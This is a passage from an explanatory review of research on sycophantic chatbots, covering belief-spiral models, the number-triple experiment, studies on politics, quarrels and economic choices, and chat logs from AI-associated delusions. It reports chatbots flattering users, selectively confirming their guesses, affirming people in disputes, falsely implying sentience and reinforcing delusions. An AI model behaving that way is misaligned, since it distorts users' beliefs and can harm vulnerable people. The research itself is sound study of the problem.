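The same guarantee limits the harm to the informed user. If she is right about everything except the sycophancy rate, she should be wrong no more than about one time in 100 when she reaches 99% confidence. So her chance of a catastrophic spiral, averaged over all the sycophancy rates she considers possible, can't be more than 1 in 99. If the risk is higher at some rates, it has to be low at others. The simulations show that awareness doesn't eliminate the danger, but full awareness would remove most of it. The researchers point out that even small increases matter at scale, and quote OpenAI's Sam Altman as saying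 that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. That is fair, but we can't learn the real percentage from the model.

Knowing that a chatbot flatters also doesn't tell a user how it chooses its replies. The Decoder mentions Eugene Torres, an accountant who recognised that his chatbot was flattering him but still came to believe he was trapped in a false universe.

### Why individual confidence rises while the average stays put

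*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) describes sycophancy as a sampling problem. In its model, a user has seen initial evidence, d₀, and gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h | d₀). She picks one hypothesis, h\*, at random, weighted by those probabilities, and tells it to the chatbot. The chatbot replies with an example, d₁.

An unbiased chatbot draws its examples from the real world, regardless of h\*. As they accumulate, the user settles on the true hypothesis, or on the one closest to the truth if the true one hasn't occurred to her. A sycophantic chatbot instead draws examples from p(d₁ | h\*), the distribution she would expect if h\* were true. She doesn't know this, so she updates her beliefs as though the examples came from the real world.

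To find what such users believe on average after one example, take the belief that each possible example would produce, multiply it by how often the chatbot gives that example, and add up the results:

average new belief in h = Σ [p(d₁ | h) p(h | d₀) / p(d₁)] × p(d₁) = p(h | d₀)

The sum runs over all possible examples, and p(d₁) appears in it twice. In the denominator, it is how likely the user thought the example was, averaged over her hypotheses. On the right, it is how often the chatbot actually produces the example. These are equal because the chatbot's examples depend on h\*, which she picked according to her own beliefs. They cancel, so the average belief does not change.

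Suppose the true rule for a set of number triples is that all three numbers are even. After seeing one triple, 100 users each give this rule a 30% chance and "rising by two" a 70% chance. Seventy of them suggest "rising by two", and the chatbot shows them a triple that fits. The other 30 suggest "even numbers" and see triples of even numbers. If a fifth of those triples also rise by two, 76 users in total see a triple rising by two, and their belief in the wrong rule goes up to 92%. The remaining 24 see a triple that rules out "rising by two". The average belief in the wrong rule is still exactly 70%. If the chatbot had drawn its examples from the true rule, only 20 users would have seen a triple rising by two, and the average would have fallen to about 18%.

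If the conversations continue, nearly everyone becomes certain of one rule or the other, and about 70 of the 100 are certain of the wrong one. Each of them has tested an idea and repeatedly seen it confirmed.

Users' average belief stays the same only because the chatbot samples fairly from the user's hypothesis, so some examples can count against it. A chatbot that always gives supporting evidence, like the fully sycophantic bot in the vaccine model, raises the average. If a group of users are 80% sure that vaccines are dangerous, one round with that bot raises their average belief to 83%.

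### An experiment in which the AI chose the examples

Batista and Griffiths tested their analysis on 557 people with a version of Wason's number task. In each of three rounds, participants saw a triple of numbers, suggested a rule, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely that rule was to be correct. Everyone started with 2, 4, 6, and the true rule was that all three numbers were even. An AI agent built on GPT-5.1, which newer models have since replaced, supplied the second and third triples, whereas Wason's students had made up their own.

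The researchers randomly gave the agent one of five sets of instructions. With one set, the agent showed triples that fitted both the participant's suggestion and the true rule. If someone suggested "increases by two", it might show 8, 10, 12. With another, it showed triples that broke the participant's rule but fitted the true one, such as 2, 8, 14. With a third, it worked through a fixed list of random even triples, whatever the participant said. The default instructions didn't specify which triples to choose. The last set didn't either, but it included instructions to validate participants' thinking enthusiastically and make them feel intelligent.

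| Triples the AI showed | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to break the participant's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the participant's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |

With the enthusiastic version, 11.8% of people found the rule. About five times as many people found it with random triples as with the default chatbot. People who saw triples chosen to fit their own guess became more confident, although more than nine in ten of them were wrong. Among those who failed to find the rule, confidence rose by 10.5 points when the triples fitted their guess and fell by 15.8 points when they didn't.

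No participant could run a biased search for examples, because the AI supplied them all. Participants could still have interpreted the triples in a biased way, but the large drop in confidence after random triples suggests that most took contrary evidence seriously. Participants were randomly assigned to the kind of triple they saw, so the rise in confidence in the confirming group must have come from what the AI showed them. Every triple shown to that group satisfied the true rule, which makes the experiment a human counterpart to the truthful but selective bot.

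The results for discovery are weaker than the results for confidence. The discovery rate was lower in the confirming group than in the disconfirming group, as predicted (8.4% against 14.1%), but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.14). The default chatbot did 8.2 points worse than the disconfirming one, but this was barely significant (p = 0.043), and only in a one-sided test. The comparison between the default chatbot and random triples wasn't among the registered predictions, though the gap is too large to be plausibly due to chance.

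Random triples worked much better than ones chosen to contradict participants, probably because a contradictory triple only has to break the participant's latest rule. Someone who suggests "increases by two" and sees 2, 8, 14 can move to "even numbers in increasing order", which is still wrong. A random triple such as 18, 4, 10 eliminates both rules at once. If this explanation is right, a chatbot that argues with its user may help her less than one that ignores her theory.

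People also dropped out at different rates. The final confidence rating was missing for 16.1% of people who saw random triples and 1.8% of those who saw confirming ones, perhaps because the random triples were frustrating. The difference in dropout probably doesn't explain the main results. If everyone missing from the random group had kept their confidence unchanged, the group's average drop would still have been about 48 points. If a sixth of the group had left without finding the rule, its discovery rate would have been about 25%.

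Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default chatbot behaved indistinguishably from the one instructed to confirm. But their equivalence test allowed discovery rates to differ by up to 11.9 percentage points, twice the default chatbot's discovery rate. The similar changes in confidence are better evidence, but the same outcome could have different causes. They suggest that the model may have learned to please people, or that it may have treated a stated hypothesis as a request for examples of it.

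The rise in confidence was also much smaller than the theory predicts for a fully naive user. Few random even triples rise by exactly two. If one in 100 did, someone who believed the triples were random draws should have multiplied her odds of "rising by two" against "even numbers" by 100 after each matching triple, so two triples would have made her almost certain. An average gain of 9.5 points falls well short of this, unless most people were already close to certain at the start. Participants may have suspected that the AI was following their suggestions, or they may have been slow to respond to evidence.

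The task took most people less than six minutes, and people have little reason to care deeply about a rule for number triples. Batista and Griffiths acknowledge that the results may differ for beliefs about politics or personal relationships. People with stronger prior beliefs could be harder to persuade, but models may also be less likely to contradict them.

### Do people allow for what a source leaves out?

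Both analyses assume that the naive user treats selected evidence as a fair sample. Two older experiments tested this assumption with computers that followed simple rules, not with chatbots.

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked people to estimate the average of six numbers, each drawn from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Participants saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them every remaining number on the same side of 100 as their guess. If there were fewer than three, it added numbers from the other side to make three. Participants knew this rule and had to answer questions about it correctly before starting.

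In one of the tasks, most participants saw 150, 110, 150 and 110. The two missing numbers had to be below 100, so the best guess for each was 70, and the best estimate of the overall average was 110. The four visible numbers average 130. The median answer was 120, halfway between the two averages, but people tended either to allow fully for the missing numbers or to ignore them altogether.

A control group had the same information, but with a 70 or 130 on the screen in place of each missing number. Their median answer was exactly 110. They had also made a first guess, so if people had been defending their guesses, the control group should have overestimated too. The error therefore came from the missing evidence. Enke found that feedback on earlier answers did not reduce it, but a prompt to remember the unseen numbers roughly halved it. This suggests that many participants could have made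 the correction but hadn't thought of it.

López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, varied what participants knew about how the evidence they saw was selected. Each participant guessed whether 10%, 40% or 60% of the balls in an urn were red. In each of ten periods, a computer drew five balls and showed the participant every red ball, but each blue one only 10% of the time. The three possibilities were equally likely, so participants should have guessed "60%" about a third of the time.

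| What participants knew | How often they guessed 60% red |
|---|---|
| The exact selection rule | 31.3% |
| That some draws were hidden, but not which | 53.1% |
| Nothing about hidden draws | 56.6% |

People who knew the exact rule corrected for it well. A vague warning made little difference, even though many participants saw samples that were almost entirely red and knew that no urn was more than 60% red. Their confidence still rose over the ten periods, and they were as confident as the people who knew the rule. People who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to make the error of treating the sample as random, because they applied that assumption more consistently.

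Knowing the rule was enough in this experiment but not in Enke's. Complexity probably explains the difference, because Enke found that people neglected the missing numbers more when the calculation was harder, even if the correction itself was equally simple. Conversations with chatbots are more complicated than either task, and nobody can give users an exact rule for how a chatbot selects its facts. Most people who have heard that chatbots are sycophantic are therefore like participants who knew only that some draws were hidden. The informed user in the vaccine model knows far more, so a public warning probably could not make spirals as rare as they are for her.

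### How confirmation bias would change the spiral

The MIT and Washington researchers argue that if their ideal user is vulnerable, real people should do worse. But not every human failing makes people easier to mislead. Someone who underreacts to all evidence, giving each reply only 30% of its proper weight, would need a lead of 38 misleading replies to reach 99% confidence in a false claim, compared with 12 for the ideal user. Real people can also stop the conversation or ask a friend. As The Decoder notes, the model reduces complex beliefs to a yes-or-no question, and how often real users spiral remains unknown.

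Confirmation bias would make a spiral worse, and could cause one even if the chatbot is impartial. Suppose a user already leans towards the view that vaccines are dangerous. She gives agreeing replies their full weight and contrary ones 30% of it, as in the first section's example. Over 100 rounds, an impartial bot gives her about 40 replies suggesting danger and 60 suggesting safety. An unbiased user would end up almost certain that vaccines are safe, but this user's odds that they are dangerous rise more than 7,000-fold, which leaves her almost certain of the danger.

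The confidence of a user with confirmation bias would change over time much like that of an unbiased user whose bot always flattered her. Researchers would need to see the bot's replies as well as the user's beliefs to tell the two cases apart. The biased user keeps her false belief even though most of the replies contradict it, while the unbiased user has seen hardly any contrary replies since the spiral began.

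## Does an agreeable chatbot push people further the way they already lean?

In the simulations described in the last section, a flattering chatbot made users surer of whatever they already leaned towards, but the only evidence from real users came from a number puzzle. Other experiments have tested agreeable chatbots on politics, personal quarrels and everyday economic decisions, with results that seem to conflict. People became surer of their own side on politics and quarrels, but on economic decisions, a chatbot that favoured each person's side still brought people with opposite leanings closer together.

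Part of the conflict comes from what the researchers compared the agreeable chatbot with. Suppose people rate how right they were in a quarrel, and average 5.2 out of 7 after talking to an agreeable chatbot and 4.2 after talking to a critical one. The agreeable chatbot may have raised the rating, the critical one may have lowered it, or both. To find out which, researchers need another group that talked to no chatbot, or to one about something unrelated.

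### Political opinions

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) included a control group in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes their design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Three groups discussed gun control, each with a different version of the chatbot: one told to validate their views, one told to question them, and one given no special instructions. The control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their support for gun control, and how certain they were, before and after the conversation. A second experiment, with 1,019 people and GPT-5, covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

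*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the validating chatbot raised certainty by 4.04 percentage points and made attitudes 2.68 points more extreme than in the control group. The critical chatbot made attitudes 2.28 points less extreme than in the control group. Nearly half of the roughly five-point difference in extremity between the two chatbots therefore came from the critical one. Without a control group, the researchers might have blamed the whole difference on flattery.

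GPT-4o without special instructions did not make people's views significantly more extreme, although the researchers had predicted it would. The study therefore shows what a chatbot can do when told to flatter, which may not be what it does by default.

The third experiment, with 1,183 people, tested the effects of facts and validation separately. Some of the agreeable and critical chatbots gave facts, while others only affirmed or challenged the user. People's attitudes ended up more extreme with the agreeable chatbot than with the critical one, but only when the chatbots gave facts. Validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation.

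This is close to what happened with the truthful but selective bot in the last section, so confirmation bias isn't needed to explain it. The validating and critical chatbots also moved people by similar amounts in opposite directions, so there is little sign that people gave contrary facts much less weight. We can't be sure, because the two sets of arguments may not have been equally strong.

The agreeable chatbots also made people more inclined to think they were better than average in traits such as intelligence and empathy. A conversation about gun control contains little evidence about how empathetic someone is, so this change is unlikely to have come from learning facts. Perhaps people felt good about themselves after hearing that they were right.

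### Quarrels

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports larger effects from three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined being a person in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where readers vote on who is in the wrong. The readers had voted against that person. Participants then read a reply that either affirmed the person's actions or sided with the Reddit readers. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a model that was either agreeable or critical.

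The table shows the difference that the agreeable replies made compared with the critical ones, on seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, first | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, second | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received a critical reply from the chatbot, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received an agreeable one.

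None of these experiments had a neutral group, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. They found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval, which makes a neutral chatbot hard to build, but a group that got no reply would have avoided the problem. Their percentages imply that people's average rating of how right they were was about 5.1 to 5.3 after agreeable replies in all three experiments, and about 3.3 to 4.2 after critical ones. The effect was therefore smaller for real conflicts mainly because critical replies left people surer they were right than in imagined conflicts. This may be because people know more about their own quarrels, and so have more to say in their own defence.

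Comparing the agreeable chatbot with a critical one is still useful for learning what people lose by asking a chatbot instead of other people. Cheng and colleagues gave 11 models 2,000 Reddit disputes in which readers had blamed the writer, and the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases on average. But comparing the two chatbots doesn't show whether talking to an agreeable one makes a writer more confident that she was right than keeping the dispute to herself would have.

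### Thirty decisions with a control group

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) included a comparison with no AI and recorded which way people leaned beforehand. They took 30 tasks from an earlier economics project so they could not pick ones likely to give a particular answer. The tasks included splitting $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, sharing money with a stranger, estimating a tax bill and judging a policy that would raise both incomes and prices.

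About 1,500 American adults each did ten of the tasks. After reading about a decision, they chose between two leanings, such as "Send little or nothing" and "Send a substantial amount". Then, at random for each task, they decided straight away, talked to a standard chatbot, or talked to a more sycophantic one. The chats lasted about three minutes and began with a message that told the chatbot which way the person was leaning. The only difference between the chatbots was an extra instruction telling the more sycophantic one to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

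The standard chatbot was already sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 arguments that might come up in the tasks and had another language model record which ones the chatbot used. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to use an argument if it supported the user's leaning. On average, 62% of the arguments in a conversation were on the user's side, and the extra instruction raised this to 77%.

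Without a chatbot, the choices of people with opposite leanings were on average 1.03 standard deviations apart. The standard chatbot narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, with both groups moving by about the same amount. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed it by 0.03 standard deviations, which could be chance. The added sycophancy weakened the convergence but did not push people's choices significantly further apart than having no chatbot. The uncertainty in the estimate leaves room for a divergence of only about 0.04 standard deviations.

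Two of the published conversations show how this might happen. Both users were deciding how much of $3 to put into a fund shared with two strangers, and both leaned towards giving little. The standard chatbot gave its user more to think about. It agreed that holding back was tempting, worked out that each dollar would return only 40 cents to the user, and suggested a moderate contribution as a compromise. That user gave $1.61. The more sycophantic chatbot told the other user to trust his instincts, and he gave nothing. These are only two people, and they might have given different amounts whichever chatbot they used.

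The 0.22 figure probably overstates the effect a little. In three of the tasks people could only choose yes or no, so anything that made their answers more erratic would bring the groups' averages closer together. Suppose 80% of one group and 20% of the other would cooperate with a partner. If talking to a chatbot makes a random tenth of each group switch answers, the rates become 74% and 26%, although nobody has learned anything. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced these choices with ratings of how certain people were, the convergence fell to about 0.14 standard deviations, which is still too large to be chance.

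The estimates pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 tasks, and ten of these were at least marginally significant. Only one task, on how much people would pay for coffee, showed a marginally significant divergence. With 30 tasks, one or two such results would be unsurprising even if the chatbot had no effect.

Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82% predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would push the groups apart. The groups actually converged, and only 10% of the researchers predicted a convergence at least that large. The survey asked about sycophancy just before asking for the prediction, which may have made divergence seem more likely. Most of the researchers who predicted convergence thought blatant flattery would backfire and make people reconsider. If that were right, more flattery should have caused more convergence, but it did not.

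### What the chatbot added

Seven of the tasks had a correct answer, and people's errors on these were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after talking to the standard chatbot than without it. In one task, 60% of the marbles in the Red Bag are red, compared with 40% in the Blue Bag. Someone picked a bag, with the Blue Bag twice as likely to be picked as the Red Bag, and drew a red marble from it. The chance that the marble came from the Red Bag is 43%. People who lean towards the Red Bag may be thinking only of the marble's color, and people who lean heavily towards the Blue Bag may be thinking only of how likely each bag was to be picked. A chatbot that mentions both facts moves both groups closer to 43%, and therefore closer to each other.

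The conversations fit this explanation. Groups converged more when the chatbot gave more checkable facts and, in tasks with a correct answer, when it mentioned a number close to that answer. The length of the chat and the number of questions the chatbot asked made no detectable difference, so people probably weren't just benefiting from extra time to think. But people influenced what the chatbot told them, so these are only correlations.

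The more sycophantic chatbot gave fewer facts and mentioned the right answer less often. It had less effect on accuracy (0.04 standard deviations after adjusting for differences between tasks and people, which could be due to chance). But on tasks without a correct answer, it made people more confident in their choices than the standard chatbot did.

The more sycophantic chatbot also widened the gap in confidence between people with opposite leanings. Participants rated how sure they were that the best choice lay on one side of a fixed point, such as giving away more than $1.50. The two groups' ratings ended up 0.12 standard deviations further apart with this chatbot than without a chatbot. So the finding that sycophancy caused no divergence applies to people's choices but not to their confidence.

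### Do users allow for flattery?

To explain why a slanted chatbot brings people together, Conlon and Schwardmann propose that users expect the slant and correct for it. Their formula for the change in the gap between two users with opposite leanings can be written as

change in gap = w × [2 × (actual slant − expected slant) − initial gap]

where w is the weight a user gives to the chatbot's advice instead of her own first view. The slant is how far the chatbot shifts its advice towards the user's side. It counts twice because the chatbot shifts its advice in opposite directions for the two users.

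Suppose one user plans to put $700 of her $1,000 into the stock fund, and another plans to put in $300. The chatbot estimates that $500 is best, but it slants its advice by $100 towards each user's plan, so it recommends $600 to her and $400 to him. If both expect a $100 slant, both can work out that the estimate is $500. If each then gives that estimate a weight of 20% and their own plan 80%, she moves to $660 and he moves to $340, and the gap between them shrinks from $400 to $320. The table gives the results for other slants.

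| Actual slant | Expected slant | Final choices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | $660 and $340 | $320 |
| $300 | $300 | $660 and $340 | $320 |
| $300 | $100 | $700 and $300 | $400 |
| $400 | $100 | $720 and $280 | $440 |
| $100 | $0 | $680 and $320 | $360 |

In this model, a slant that users expect does no harm, however large it is, because they already know the usual slant from experience. The informed user in the vaccine simulations, by contrast, had to work out how often her chatbot flattered her. Only an unexpected slant misleads users in this model, and it pushes them apart only if it is more than half the initial gap.

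The experiment's main results fit the model. If the standard chatbot was about as sycophantic as users expected, closing a fifth of the gap implies that they gave its advice a weight of about 21%. The more sycophantic chatbot's extra slant would then have been equivalent to about 0.44 standard deviations, just short of the 0.51 needed for their views to diverge. But even naive users, who take the advice at face value, move closer together when the slant is small (last row of the table), so convergence alone is not evidence that people correct for flattery.

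Conlon and Schwardmann find support for the correction in differences between users. People who use AI at least weekly should have a better sense of how sycophantic it is, and with the standard chatbot they converged more than people who use it less. The table shows the change in the gap in standard deviations, with negative numbers indicating convergence.

| Participants | Standard chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
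|---|---|---|
| Use AI weekly or more | −0.26 | −0.03 |
| Use AI less often | −0.10 | −0.03 |

The right-hand column is a problem for this explanation. Someone who underestimates the usual slant should underestimate it with both chatbots. According to the formula, infrequent users should therefore have converged 0.16 standard deviations less than frequent users in both columns, but the two groups did not differ with the more sycophantic chatbot.

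A difference in trust fits better. If both groups expect the same slant but frequent users give the chatbot's advice more weight, w is larger for frequent users, which increases the convergence the standard chatbot causes. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the part of the formula in brackets is close to zero, so a larger w makes little difference. Frequent users also found the conversations more useful, by 0.43 standard deviations. The estimates are too noisy to rule out the original explanation, and frequent users differ from others in many ways. A direct test would be to ask people, before they see the advice, how slanted they expect it to be.

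Other evidence casts doubt on whether users knowingly correct for flattery. In the political experiments, people considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the critical ones highly biased. Participants in the quarrel experiments often called the agreeable chatbots "objective", "fair" or "honest". People could still give agreement less weight out of habit, without thinking the chatbot biased, but they don't seem to have recognised the flattery that the model assumes they correct for.

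### Trust and the wish to use a chatbot again

Agreement makes people trust a chatbot more, at least compared with criticism. In the experiments on quarrels, people rated the agreeable AI 6% to 8% higher for capability and 6% to 9% higher for integrity, and were about 13% more willing to return to it. The replies were assigned at random, so agreement must have caused the extra trust. This strengthens the earlier doubts about studies that measured trust only after people had used the chatbot.

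The second experiment with imagined disputes also varied trust separately from agreement. Participants read the same replies, but some thought a human had written them and others thought an AI had. They trusted the supposed human more, by 0.56 points for capability and 1.09 for integrity, and rated the advice as better. But the label made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. As in Spearing and colleagues' experiment, people can be wary of a source and still be influenced by it.

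Whether people prefer a more agreeable chatbot depends on the alternative. Rathje and colleagues and Cheng and colleagues both report that people prefer it to one that criticises them. But in the economic tasks, where the alternative was a mildly sycophantic chatbot, people rated the more sycophantic one as slightly less useful and less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though this difference was only marginally significant. These differences are tiny, but they give no reason to think that users want ever more flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already supply about as much as people like.

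To see whether their standard chatbot was typical, the researchers sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including the models behind the leading chat products in September 2026. All 102 gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the standard chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the study's more sycophantic chatbot. Sycophancy by this measure has shown no significant trend since 2024. The test used only each model's first reply, so it didn't measure how far a model gives way after a user objects, the main weakness in the climate tests described earlier.

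### Why the experiments disagree

| What people discussed | Agreeable chatbot | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | Told to validate | Chat about cats and dogs | More extreme and more certain |
| Politics | GPT-4o, no instructions | Chat about cats and dogs | No significant change in extremity |
| A real quarrel | Told to affirm | Critical AI | Surer of being right, less willing to make amends |
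| Economic decisions | Standard | No chatbot | Choices closer together |
| Economic decisions | Told to build confidence | No chatbot | No significant change in choices, confidence further apart |

Much of the conflict disappears once we consider the comparison groups. Neither of the chatbots without instructions to flatter made people significantly more extreme than the control group. Chatbots told to flatter made people more certain in both the political and the economic experiments, but changed their positions less or not at all. Sycophancy may affect how sure people feel more easily than what they choose. The quarrel experiments measured people's intentions and how right they felt, which may be as easy to shift as certainty. Participants in those experiments also had to judge themselves, and most people have more reason to want a favourable answer about themselves than about marbles.

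A second difference is how much the chatbot could add. In an economic task it could work out a payoff or point out a forgotten risk, but in a quarrel it had only the user's account. It could still have raised the other person's point of view, and the agreeable replies did this less often than the critical ones. In the political experiments, the chatbots had facts to offer, and people moved towards whichever side the facts favoured. So new information seems to bring people together when enough of it goes against their leaning, and to push them apart when it is all on one side. This explanation is plausible but untested, because the experiments differed in many other ways too. Among the economic tasks, people converged about half as much on the eight that involved moral questions as on the others (0.07 against 0.16 standard deviations), but a difference of that size could easily be chance.

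All these conversations were short. The economic experiment found no trend over its ten tasks, but each task was about something new, so a belief could not build up as it does in a spiral. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five studies with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks. They conclude that sycophantic AI changes how users approach their closest relationships. That is a different outcome from becoming more extreme, but it suggests that a three-minute chat can miss some effects of regular use.

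People's views converged in the economic tasks, which is evidence against a strong confirmation bias there. The standard chatbot gave about five arguments supporting a user's leaning for every three opposing it. If people had mostly ignored the opposing arguments, their views should have ended up further apart, or at least no closer. A milder bias is possible. Each extra supporting argument was associated with a gap about 0.32 standard deviations wider, and each extra opposing argument with a gap about 0.24 narrower. Opposing arguments therefore seem to have counted about three quarters as much as supporting ones, although the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.09), and people's own messages affected which arguments they heard.

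These results don't show that chatbots correct false beliefs. Most of the tasks had no correct answer, and those that did mainly involved calculations people had just encountered rather than long-held misconceptions. Convergence also measures agreement, not accuracy. In the film experiments, people who copied the chatbot agreed closely with each other on the wrong answers. If one person is 80% sure that antibiotics shorten colds, another is 20% sure, and each moves a fifth of the way towards the other, they end up at 68% and 32%. They are closer together, but because antibiotics don't shorten colds, the doubter's belief is now less accurate.

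## What do the transcripts of people with delusions show?

The experiments in the last section mostly lasted minutes. In the most worrying reported cases, people talked with chatbots for weeks or months and came to believe things that damaged their careers and relationships. At least one of them died by suicide. Researchers can't ethically induce such episodes, so they have to work from medical records and saved conversations.

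### The cases and their name

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional who had studied language models and understood how they work. After a "36-hour sleep deficit", she asked GPT-4o whether her brother, a software engineer who had died three years earlier, had left behind an AI version of himself. The chatbot said that a full download of his consciousness was impossible, but it also listed traces of him online, told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging, and assured her that she wasn't crazy. Within hours she was in a psychiatric hospital, convinced that she could communicate with him. Her delusions resolved with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

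Newspapers call such cases "AI psychosis". Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality that can include delusions, disorganised thinking and hallucinations, such as hearing voices. The newspapers' term is not a formal diagnosis, and Pierre, who works at UCSF, prefers "AI-associated psychosis", which leaves the cause open (UCSF, 2026). Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, write "AI delusions" instead, because a delusion is a symptom and the people they studied had not necessarily received a diagnosis.

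Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that doesn't change in response to contrary evidence. By this definition, anyone with a delusion treats contrary evidence much as a person with extreme confirmation bias would. A more informative question is whether the bias helped the belief form, or whether something else produced a belief that the person then defended.

### Whether chatbots cause delusions or colour them

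*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) argues that it takes both a chatbot and a user to produce these episodes. The title refers to a rare condition in which two people share a delusion and strengthen it in each other. In this account, a feedback loop begins when a user mentions a suspicion and a sycophantic chatbot validates it in fluent, confident language.

Confirmation bias affects both chatbot users and the people who rate replies during a model's training. Users give extra weight to replies that suit them and may choose a chatbot because it agrees with them. Raters reward agreement, which helps make the model sycophantic. A user with little confirmation bias can therefore still be harmed by the raters' bias.

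Dohnány and colleagues tested the idea with 300 simulated conversations, in which one copy of GPT-4o-mini played users with different levels of paranoia and another played the chatbot. Each conversation began with the user wondering why colleagues hadn't invited her to lunch. Paranoia in either copy's message predicted paranoia in the other's next one. But the researchers had told the chatbot to adopt one of six personas, some of which reinforced paranoia, and no human took part. As they acknowledge, the simulation can reveal little about human thinking, so it is better evidence that a chatbot adapts to a paranoid user than that a user adapts to a chatbot.

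Chatbots may instead give a delusion its subject matter without causing it. People with psychosis have long had delusions about radio and television, and few psychiatrists would conclude that broadcasting made them ill. Pierre and colleagues raise this possibility, and their own case gives it some support. Ms. A took a prescribed stimulant, had a mood disorder, had hardly slept, and described herself as prone to magical thinking. Her delusions returned three months later, largely without encouragement from ChatGPT, after she had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant and lost sleep again.

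For her first episode, though, they concluded from reading her conversations that the chatbot had helped her delusions to form. Amandeep Jutla, a neuropsychiatrist who wasn't involved in the case, told Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* that it was unlikely to have been the sole cause, which is compatible with their conclusion.

Risk factors alone can't settle the dispute. Suppose people as vulnerable as Ms. A have a 2% chance of a psychotic episode during a bad month, and a chatbot raises it to 6%. Everyone who falls ill will have risk factors, but two thirds of them would have stayed well without the chatbot. A psychiatrist who examined one of these patients could not tell whether that patient would have fallen ill anyway.

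Drug use complicates other cases. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s whose chatbot seemed to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The diagnosis in the title attributes the episode to a substance, which makes the chatbot a secondary factor.

### Nineteen people's conversations

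Moore and colleagues collected the chatbot conversations of 19 people, in some cases from their families. Many came through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that AI has harmed them. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the model is known, it is mostly GPT-4o. Half the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was 82, so a minority of very long conversations must contain most of the messages.

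About half of the logs involved supposed scientific breakthroughs, such as faster-than-light travel, and about half involved discussions of whether AI is sentient. One participant moved from physics theories to founding a church and writing as a prophet. Another came to believe that OpenAI was committing genocide against conscious AIs, and died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

The researchers used a Gemini model to label each message for up to 28 features, and it found signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. This figure is hard to interpret because it includes messages that summarised what the user had just written, which a good listener might also do, and because there was no comparison group of ordinary conversations. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages, which is a more specific result. They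 also sometimes explained away evidence against a user's theory, so a user who accepts the chatbot's explanation may seem to be the one discounting that evidence.

All 19 participants treated the chatbot as sentient, and in all but one log the chatbot claimed feelings or implied that it was conscious. Such claims are little or no evidence that a chatbot has feelings, because a model trained on human writing can produce them either way, though a user might think the chatbot is the best available source on the subject. Trusting its answers about physics or medicine is not a good reason to trust what it says about itself.

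When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was about seven times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side, and more than 50% longer after the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Such messages may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed in a conversation may have steered it toward romance or sentience.

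### Four paths of influence

Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tested whether the chatbots had influenced the users. They used nearly the same data, so the two studies are not independent evidence. After cleaning, the data contained 390,447 messages. A language model labelled a message as endorsing a delusion if its writer seemed to believe something impossible or wildly implausible. It gave this label to 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots'.

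The researchers then built a statistical model that predicts whether the next message will endorse a delusion. In the model, each message that endorses a delusion makes later ones more likely to do so. This effect fades with time and adds to the effects of other such messages. The user and the chatbot can each influence both their own later messages and the other's, so the model includes four paths of influence.

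Each path has a strength and a half-life. Strength is the size of the push before it fades, on the log-odds scale. Half-life is the number of turns before half of the push is gone, counting only the recipient's turns. A push takes one turn to affect anything, so a strong push with a short half-life has already faded a lot by the next message. The table gives the published estimates and what they imply for the odds that later messages will endorse a delusion.

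| Path | Strength | Half-life (turns) | Odds for the next message | Odds for the third message | Average influence (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | × 3.5 | × 1.06 | 0.24 |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | × 1.7 | × 1.10 | 0.38 |
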